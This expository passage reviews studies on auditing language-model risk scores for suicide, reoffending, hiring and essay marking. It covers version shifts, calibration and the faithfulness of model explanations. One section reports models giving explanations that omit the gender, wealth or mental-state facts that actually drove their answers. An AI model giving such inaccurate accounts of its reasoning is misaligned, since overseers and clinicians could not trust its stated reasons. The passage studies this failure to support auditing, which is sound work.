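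The model may also have missed some cases because of how the system supplied the transcripts. For each question, the software searched the conversation and gave the model only the five most relevant passages, each about 500 tokens long. Users sent a median of 74 messages in low-risk conversations and 370 in very-high-risk ones, so the model probably saw a smaller share of the text in the most serious conversations.

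### Level shifts and weight shifts

A simple formula separates a level shift from a weight shift:

score = a + b × fact

The fact is coded as 1 if the description includes it and 0 if it doesn't. Both a and b depend on the model version. A change in a is a level shift, and a change in b is a weight shift.

Suppose a clinic refers everyone who scores 7 or more to a crisis team. Three versions of a model score the electrician with and without a previous suicide attempt:

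| Version | a | b | Score without attempt | Score with attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Versions A and B both add two points for a previous attempt. An experiment that changes only that fact would therefore give the same result for both, but the clinic would refer the man only under version B. If B scores everyone one point higher than A does, the clinic can refer the same people as before by raising the threshold to 8.

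Versions A and C give the electrician the same score when he has no previous attempt, but adding the attempt changes his score by different amounts. Raising the threshold to 8 would undo the change for him, but a patient with no previous attempt who scored 7 under both versions would then lose a referral, even though that patient's score hadn't changed.

Versions B and C both give the electrician a 7 with the attempt, so that score alone can't show which repair the clinic needs. It has to score him with and without the attempt under both the old and the new version:

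weight shift = (new score with fact − new score without) − (old score with fact − old score without)

Moving from A to B gives a weight shift of 0, and moving from A to C gives 1. A weight shift is calculated from four scores, so it is noisier than a comparison of two. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point and each score is an average of five runs, the standard error is about 0.89 points for the weight shift and 0.63 for the change in a single score. One vignette is therefore not enough to detect a weight shift of one point.

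The average score across all patients can also hide the change. If one patient in five has a previous attempt and the patients otherwise resemble the electrician, replacing A with C raises the average only from 4.4 to 4.6, even though the score of every patient with a previous attempt rises by a full point.

### ChatGPT and clinicians in 2023

*Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023) is an early comparison of versions that allows a rough test for both kinds of shift. The researchers gave ChatGPT four vignettes about a woman called Jane, varying whether she felt like a burden to others and whether she felt she didn't belong. They ran each vignette three times on the May 2023 versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, and compared the ratings with their earlier results for the March version of ChatGPT-3.5 and with published ratings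 from 379 mental health professionals.

The figures below come from the paper's averages for the risk of a suicide attempt, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last two columns show how much each feeling added.

| Rater | Average of four vignettes | Feeling like a burden | Feeling she didn't belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 3.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| ChatGPT-4, May | 3.1 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, May | 2.1 | +0.55 | +0.75 |
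| ChatGPT-3.5, March | 1.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

ChatGPT-4 rated the risk about a point higher than the May version of ChatGPT-3.5 and gave more than twice as much weight to feeling like a burden. With three runs per vignette, only the difference in ratings is clear. Judging by the spread of ratings that the paper reports, that difference is about three times its standard error, while the difference in weight is about the same size as its standard error.

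The March version rated three of the four vignettes 1.5 and the one in which Jane had both feelings 2.7. Each feeling therefore had an average effect of 0.6, even though neither changed the rating on its own. The May version's rating changed with each feeling alone, but there were so few runs that this difference between the versions could also be noise.

ChatGPT-4 didn't agree with the professionals on every question. It rated Jane's emotional pain about one standard deviation higher than they did, so a clinic couldn't measure how far a version's ratings differed from the professionals' on one question and apply that difference to another. All three versions are no longer available, so the comparison is now only of historical interest.

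### Three systems and four veterans

Replacing a model can change the recommended action as well as the score. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* compared ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Google Gemini in July 2024. Each system assessed four fictional veterans ten times, using a table from the US veterans' health service that links levels of risk to suitable care. Acute risk covers the next minutes to days, and chronic risk a longer period.

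| System | Acute risk, 1 to 9 | Chronic risk, 1 to 9 | Care, from 1 (hospital) to 4 (usual follow-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 7.05 | 6.80 | 1.25 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 8.73 | 7.58 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 7.85 | 6.55 | 1.75 |

ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran in every run. These recommendations were perfectly repeatable, but they wouldn't help a hospital with one free bed decide whom to admit. They weren't clearly wrong, because professionals had rated three of the four veterans at high acute risk and, according to the table, such patients would usually need to be in hospital. The systems disagreed most about Linda, whose long-term risk was low. ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for her all ten times, while the other two systems averaged about 2.3 on the care scale.

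ChatGPT-3.5 rated acute risk lower than Gemini did but recommended more restrictive care. A service that switched between them could therefore get different recommendations even if it adjusted the risk scores to match. The paper's discussion describes both systems as recommending outpatient care on average, but that doesn't fit the figures for ChatGPT-3.5, whose average of 1.25 over 40 runs means it chose hospital at least 30 times.

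Across the three systems, care recommendations followed the chronic risk ratings rather than the acute ones, even though the table tied hospital care to acute risk. The order of the questions may explain this, because each system rated chronic risk immediately before recommending care. The study covers only two days, and its researchers ask others to repeat it on newer versions of the systems.

### Facts whose effect changes between versions

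The clearest evidence of a weight shift comes from hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a White or a Black applicant. The models had to say yes or no to a telephone interview. Three of them are successive small models from OpenAI:

| Model | Release | Applicants accepted | White rate minus Black rate, in percentage points | Same gap in log odds |
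|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.01 |

The log odds in the last column, calculated from the published rates, suggest that for OpenAI's models the bias mostly disappeared and hardly reversed. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black applicants, but by less than a tenth as much as GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured White ones. The gap for GPT-5.4-mini isn't statistically significant.

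Replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini cut the share of applicants accepted by 43 percentage points, while the racial gap changed by less than three. An employer that checked only for racial bias would have missed the much larger fall in acceptances.

Among the 13 models released after 2023, none significantly favoured White applicants, and seven favoured Black applicants after a correction for the number of tests. But the only older model was GPT-3.5-turbo. Vohra and Ravikiran later found no racial difference that remained significant after correction in any of the five models they tested, only one of which was among these 14.

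Legal judgements give a less consistent picture. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment in which American federal judges had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation or showed no remorse and mocked the court. This shouldn't affect the legal question, but the judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic. GPT-4o showed no significant difference in 100 runs. The researchers then tested six other models, most of them newer, at two temperatures:

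| Model | Leniency to sympathetic defendant, temperature 0.7 | Same, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reversed | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | No | Yes |

Two of the six models gave different results at different temperatures. Some of the apparent differences between versions, including the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could therefore be noise.

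The prompts also differed, because GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received summaries of the longest documents while the other models received the full text. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries probably removed the subtle signs of the defendant's character. But by their own description of the method, those signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the two sides' arguments, which GPT-4o received in full. The material it missed came from the trial judgment and the earlier case that served as precedent. If the summaries affected GPT-4o, they must have done so in some other way, such as by making the prompt much shorter.

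Changing the instructions to GPT-4o also changed the result. When the researchers asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding as a judge, the defendant's character had a significant effect. According to the paper, GPT-4o was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. Comparisons of model versions therefore need to keep the instructions, documents and temperature the same.

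### A fixed set of reference cases

Sunkavalli's essay audit meets that standard better than any of these studies. Every model marked the same essays under the same instructions, and the author fixed the main analysis in advance. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of model | Shift in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
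| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift was 13% of the scale. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' marks would have dropped by 133 points with no change in their writing. The shifts had no consistent direction, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and harsher in the next.

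Correlation with human marks is a common check on automated marking, but it would be a poor guide here because subtracting 100 points from every essay's mark would leave it unchanged. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average marks differed by up to 219 points.

Sunkavalli recommends keeping a fixed set of cases and scoring them again with each new version. In simulations using the audit's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100. A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detection:

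cases = 8 × (standard deviation of the changes / size of the shift)²

Suppose a clinic uses a risk score from 0 to 10, and the change in score between model versions varies by one point from case to case. Detecting a level shift of half a point would require about 32 vignettes. Detecting a weight shift of half a point would require about 64, each scored with and without the fact, because the calculation combines the noise from two changes.

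A 13% shift in essay marks doesn't imply a shift of that size in suicide or reoffending scores. The essay models also had an official marking scheme and human marks to compare with, whereas a model that someone simply asks for a man's risk of suicide has neither. The audit used one hosting platform, so it can't separate changes in the models from changes in the software that ran them. A clinic that relies on a hosted model would see its scores change in either case.

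The reference cases can also be used to correct a level shift. With 100 of them, Sunkavalli removed almost all of the 133-point drop on average, and 95% of individual corrections were within 13 points. Individual decisions were still unreliable, however. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays originally passed on the human marks but failed on Nova Lite's. After correction this fell to 10%, but another 16% now passed on Nova Lite's marks after failing on the human ones.

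A model's harshness can depend on the quality of the work it grades. In two of four sets of English essays, the models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. The pattern was reversed in one set and absent in another. A risk model could similarly score severe cases too low and mild ones too high, and adding the same number to every score wouldn't fix that. The reference cases therefore need to cover the whole range of severity, including cases close to the referral threshold.

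A clinic also has to score its reference cases before the old version is withdrawn. Partway through the audit, the hosting platform stopped giving Sunkavalli access to Claude Sonnet 4. Sunkavalli could compare it with Sonnet 4.5 only because Sonnet 4 had already finished marking the Brazilian essays.

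## Checks against outcomes, human judgement and the model's own reasons

A fixed set of reference cases can show that a model's scores have changed, but not that they were right to begin with. A model could give the electrician a 4 on every run, keep that score when someone rewords his description, raise it to 7 when they add a previous suicide attempt, and still misjudge his risk badly. Detecting that error takes evidence from outside the model, such as what later happened to the people it scored or how human judges rated the same cases. Users may also take the reasons a model gives as evidence that its score is sound, and editing the case description can test those reasons.

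### A numerical example of calibration

If a model is calibrated, 30% of the people to whom it gives a score of 0.3 go on to have the outcome. Suppose the descriptions of 200 released prisoners match in every respect, except that half of the prisoners have an earlier conviction. A model gives the same two scores on every run and under every rewording:

| | People | Score | Expected to reoffend | Reoffended |
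|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conviction | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 |
| Earlier conviction | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 60 |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups people by score, adds up the gaps between expected and actual numbers, and divides by the number of people:

calibration error = (|20 − 30| + |80 − 60|) / 200 = 0.15

This model is perfectly stable and passes a direction test, because the conviction raises the score. But the score rises by 60 percentage points when the real difference is 30. Unlike vignettes, outcome records can therefore provide an estimate of how large a warranted change should be. Real records rarely allow such a simple comparison, because people with convictions usually differ from others in many other ways.

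Scores of 0.3 and 0.6 would reduce the calibration error to zero without changing the ranking. With either pair of scores, the model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A nurse choosing which five patients to visit needs only a good ranking, but a clinic that calls in everyone whose risk is above 10% also needs calibrated scores.

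Rare outcomes make calibration hard to check. If 0.5% of the people with a certain score attempt suicide within a year, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain between one and nine attempts. A sample of that size isn't enough to tell a true rate of 0.3% from one of 0.7%.

### Useful rankings and poor probabilities in 2024

When Cruz and colleagues tested their 17 models on census records, most of the models ranked people well but gave poor probabilities. Using their software, folktexts, they asked each model the income question about 160,000 people. These are some of the results, with ranking measured as in the example above:

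| Model | Calibration error, lettered choice | Calibration error, written probability | Ranking, lettered choice | Ranking, written probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

All four language models had extra training in following instructions. Logistic regression trained on 1.5 million of these records had a calibration error of 0.03 and a ranking score of 0.79, and XGBoost had 0.00 and 0.90. With lettered choices, the language models ranked people better than logistic regression, even though they had no training on the records, but their calibration errors were much larger. Gemma 7B gave nearly everyone a high probability of having a high income, but still ranked people well.

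Asking for a written probability improved calibration for most of the models trained to follow instructions, though it usually made their ranking slightly worse. Good calibration on one question didn't carry over to others. At least one model was well calibrated on each of five census questions, but it was a different model each time.

The researchers also checked calibration separately by race. Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were 0.17 lower on average than those of Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. In Yi 34B the gap was 0.13, and the other models had no gap as striking. An experiment that changes only the stated race could miss such a gap, because the model might underestimate Black people's incomes because of how it weighs other facts, such as occupation, that stay the same in the experiment.

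All 17 models are now old, and the outcome they predicted, income, isn't a harm. In a more recent study, *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026), language models played prosecutor, defence and judge in debates about whether young American offenders would be rearrested within three years. The judge gave a verdict and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The researchers report that stated confidence didn't correlate with accuracy, though the debates used small open models. The task is also hard for conventional methods. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would be right 72% of the time, and the most accurate conventional model reached 76%.

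### Language models, laypeople and COMPAS

*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with COMPAS and with ordinary people, using records of 1,000 defendants from Florida. In an earlier study, twenty online workers per defendant had predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and the majority vote counted as the human prediction. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo answered the same question.

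According to the arrest records, 47.6% of the defendants reoffended. People and COMPAS predicted reoffending at close to that rate, while all three language models predicted it too often. Llama's results were the same in all three runs, so repeating the test would not have revealed that its predictions were too high.

The language models' accuracy was on average within two percentage points of COMPAS's, but their predictions matched COMPAS's for only 60% to 67% of defendants, compared with 83% to 87% for people's predictions. If a model and a group of people were each right about two thirds of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in about 56% of cases. With the same accuracy, 85% agreement would mean that people were also wrong in about three quarters of the cases the model got wrong. Agreement with human judges is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is correct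 when the judges are often wrong.

Mallari and colleagues gave Llama an instruction against discrimination like the one that had worked on Claude 2.0 in DiscrimEval. Llama then predicted reoffending far less often, and checking its predictions against outcomes showed that its accuracy had fallen in almost every group. If a model answers "no" for nearly everyone, its answers can't differ much by race, so a test that only swapped the defendants' race might have counted this change as an improvement.

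Adding a photograph changed the predictions too, and so did adding a blank placeholder image. The researchers attribute this to the mere presence of an image. However, only the prompts with images gave the model the role of a judge, so that instruction may explain some of the change.

### Prior records that didn't predict rearrest

A model can rely on a sensible risk factor and still be wrong about the people it assesses. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, used GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's older small models, to predict which of 1,003 people arrested on drug-related charges in Washington DC would be arrested again within four years. When they asked about each person separately, the model predicted that nobody would be arrested again.

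The researchers then sorted defendants into groups of about 100 with similar risk according to a conventional model. Within each group, they showed the language model every pair of defendants in both orders and asked which was more likely to reoffend, which took almost 100,000 prompts. A defendant's score was the share of comparisons in which the language model chose that person.

These scores did not significantly improve a prediction based on the ordinary facts in the records. In its one-sentence explanations, the model mostly cited past arrests and convictions, and its scores did correlate more strongly with those facts than with any others. But a criminal record didn't predict rearrest in this sample, although other research links it to reoffending. Age was the best predictor, but it predicted rearrest only weakly.

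The test was demanding because the grouping had already removed much of the difference in risk between the people being compared. The model's scores added nothing to the conventional prediction, but they might still be useful on their own. The result also complicates direction tests like the one on bail decisions, because whether a new fact warrants a different score can depend on the population. GPT-4o mini would probably pass a test that added convictions to these defendants' records, even though outcomes in this group did not support a higher score.

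### Equally accurate models that disagree

Outcome data can't always show which of two scores is right. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this problem with records from RisCanvi, a conventional statistical tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each fact and never lower the score when a fact gets worse. All 78 had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

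Two of these systems picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%, and the disagreements mostly involved scores near the cut-off. Yet the systems gave very different numbers of points to individual facts, so the weights on those facts can change while most decisions stay the same.

If a prison service replaced one of these systems with another, the prediction would typically change for about 9% of people, with little effect on overall accuracy. The same could happen when a new language model replaces an old one, and a changed answer near the cut-off wouldn't show that the new version was worse. The 9% figure may be low because the 78 systems were all subject to the same rules about direction and fairness. Earlier studies of COMPAS data often found more disagreement.

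For people on whom the systems disagree, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 scores. They tested this on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison under a new sentence within five years:

| | Accuracy | Non-returners wrongly flagged | Returners missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| A single new system, average of ten | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
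| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

A tool that flagged nobody would have been right 71% of the time, so the current tool's accuracy is weak evidence of how well it works. Taking the lowest score greatly reduced false alarms compared with a single new system, but it missed nearly twice as many of the people who returned. Raising the cut-off of a single system would also reduce false alarms, so some of the gain may come from flagging fewer people.

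Singh and Castillo justify their policy with the principle that doubt should favour the accused, because a prisoner with a high score can be denied parole. That argument doesn't apply to a suicide risk score that leads only to an offer of help. A crisis team with several equally good scores might reasonably act on the highest.

### Physicians under the same edits

A model's response to a harmless edit is harder to treat as a defect specific to models if the edit also changes what doctors recommend. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten physicians with five language models on altered medical cases. They used the same three questions as MedPerturb and the same four kinds of edit to the patient's gender and the tone of the description.

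Three physicians judged each original case, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the majority 91.7% of the time and physicians matched it 90.5%. Each physician's vote counted towards the majority, so if the 90.5% is an average of individual votes, the three physicians split on more than a quarter of the judgements.

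Colourful language reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. The researchers conclude that models are more sensitive than physicians to changes in gender and tone. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse.

An edit might accidentally have changed something medically important. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the edit:

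| Rater | Average change in accuracy after an edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

This table is good evidence that models can change their answers when physicians don't. It can't show how much steadier physicians are, because the researchers removed the cases in which the physicians' majority changed. A fairer comparison would use one panel of physicians to select the cases and another to measure stability. The analysis also has no matched paraphrases as a control. MedGemma was among the steadiest models but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases. None of the five models is a current leading model.

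Other comparisons suggest that whether people are steadier than models depends on what changes. As conversations grew longer, clinicians recognised suicidal statements more consistently than models did. But adding a sexual assault to a case changed mental health professionals' main diagnosis more often than the models', and a defendant's irrelevant good character swayed American judges but had no significant effect on GPT-4o. None of these experiments changed a person's criminal record, housing or income, so they don't show whether people would be steadier than models when those details change.

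### Ratings by people who had lived through the risk

Vowels and colleagues instead compared the models' ratings with those of the survey participants themselves. Each of the 180 participants rated the highest risk they had faced as none, low, medium or high. GPT-4's ratings of vignettes based on the survey matched the participants' ratings in 84% of cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet's did in 81%. Agreement was highest for partner violence, at 88% and 86%, and lowest for suicidality, at 80% and 78%.

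The paper also reports kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Its kappa values are higher than the raw percentages of agreement, which is impossible with ordinary kappa. The researchers may have used a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether they did.

The participants had the advantage of knowing their own lives, but they were rating a past experience that the vignettes described in the present tense. In a follow-up, 111 of them rated the vignettes' accuracy at an average of only 3.16 out of 5. GPT-4 had also helped to polish the vignettes that it later rated. For suicide, a survey can also reach only people who survived.

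Each participant rated only what had actually happened, so their own ratings can show whether a model's overall level is plausible, but not how much its score should change if a participant lost a job.

### Testing a stated reason by changing the fact

If a model's explanation of a risk score cites a past conviction, removing the conviction should change the score, and if the explanation doesn't mention gender, changing the gender shouldn't affect the score. An explanation that passes such tests is called faithful, while one that only sounds sensible is called plausible.

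In one example from *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. They included a sentence about each candidate's traits and skills, and asked the question 100 times. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. One explanation based the choice on the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and another, after the swap, based it on the older candidate's experience.

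The researchers turned this into a general measure. For each fact in a question, they estimated how far the model's answers shifted when another model changed or removed the fact, and how often the explanations cited it. Then:

faithfulness = correlation between (effect on the answers) and (share of explanations citing the fact)

A score near 1 means that explanations cite the influential facts most often. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the scores don't establish which model was most faithful. Newer models have since replaced all three.

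One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and insisted that she was fat. It asked for the best long-term treatment. These are the results for three of the facts in Claude's answers:

| Fact | Effect on the answers | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

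Her mental state had the largest effect of any fact in the question, but a doctor reading only the explanations would not have known that it mattered.

Safety training can produce similar omissions. When asked which of two volunteers, one rich and one poor, was incompetent, the GPT models nearly always declined to choose, citing a lack of evidence. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the same models often chose one of the men. The mention of wealth had apparently helped to trigger the refusals, but the explanations didn't include it.

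A model can score high on faithfulness even when its explanations leave out an important influence. On that question GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although wealth had a substantial effect and appeared in only 2% of its explanations. The measure also ignores whether a fact raised or lowered the risk score. If an explanation said that a driving licence raised a patient's risk when it had lowered the score, the measure would still count the licence as an influential fact that the explanation cited. Matton and colleagues don't compare their edits with paraphrases in these results, so some of the smaller effects may come from changes in wording.

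### Asking a model what would change its answer

Another kind of explanation states what would have to be different for the decision to change, such as what would have led to approval for a rejected borrower. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested whether seven open models could give such explanations. Each model made a decision and then edited the case to try to change its own answer. The researchers gave the model the edited case in a new prompt to check whether its answer changed.

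On the DiscrimEval decisions, the edits worked between 33% and 90% of the time. On census records from folktexts, one model almost never produced a usable edit, and the other six models' edits worked between 6% and 100% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B's edits worked in 67% of the census cases in a new prompt, but in 99% when the model could still see the earlier conversation, including the answer it was aiming for. An auditor who asks a follow-up question in the same chat may therefore see much more consistency than a new applicant would get.

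The researchers also had each model name the parts of the case that had led to its decision, then change only those parts. On DiscrimEval, the success rate fell from 90% to 47% for Llama and from 84% to 46% for Gemma 2 27B. If the named parts had determined the decision, changing them should usually have changed it. However, Llama's edits were much smaller under this instruction, so some may not have changed the named facts enough.

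Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a harder version with 150 medical exam questions and six models. Each model had to find the smallest realistic change to a question that would make a particular other option correct. One successful edit to a question about a drug dose raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose. In a failed edit, GPT-4o mini changed a man with bowel disease to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

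Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) met all the criteria. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid edits only 10% of the time. MedGemma 27B did best on both measures, answering 87.1% correctly and producing valid edits 63.3% of the time. In more than half of the failures, the answer didn't change. In another quarter, the answer changed but the model had altered too much of the case. Counting that quarter as successes would raise the overall rate to about 45%.

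The target was the first other option on the list, so the test may be unfair in cases where no small change leads to it. Language models, mostly GPT-4o mini, judged whether the edits were realistic, and no clinician checked them. The same paper reports that adding a race and sex changed 20.3% of answers. This figure is poor evidence of bias because some of those prompts contradicted themselves, such as one that introduced a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old man.

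### Auditing explanations

An auditor who reads explanations without testing them can catch some errors, such as a claim that contradicts the case file, or the risk points that models assigned to coffee and litter. Reading can also reveal prejudice that doesn't show in the final answer, as when models called a man with symptoms of schizophrenia dangerous. But it can't reveal an influence that the explanation leaves out, such as GPT-3.5's preference for women as nurses. Longer records don't solve this problem. Chun and colleagues logged every argument and private note in their simulated trials, but they still advise treating the transcripts as plausible explanations, not as proof that a verdict is correct.

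Testing the model's explanation takes more work. Suppose the electrician's description contains eight facts. An auditor could remove each fact in turn, write a matched paraphrase for each removal, and run every version five times, each time in a new chat. With five runs of the original, that is 85 runs for one person. The auditor has to include facts the explanation never mentions, because checking only the cited ones can't show whether the explanation left out a fact that affected the judgement.

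Removing one fact at a time can also make an accurate explanation look false. If a model gives a 9 to anyone with either a recent suicide attempt or a current plan, a man with both will still score 9 after the auditor deletes one of them. Each fact would seem to have no effect, but deleting both would show that the score depends on them. Facts that point to the same conclusion therefore need testing together as well as separately.
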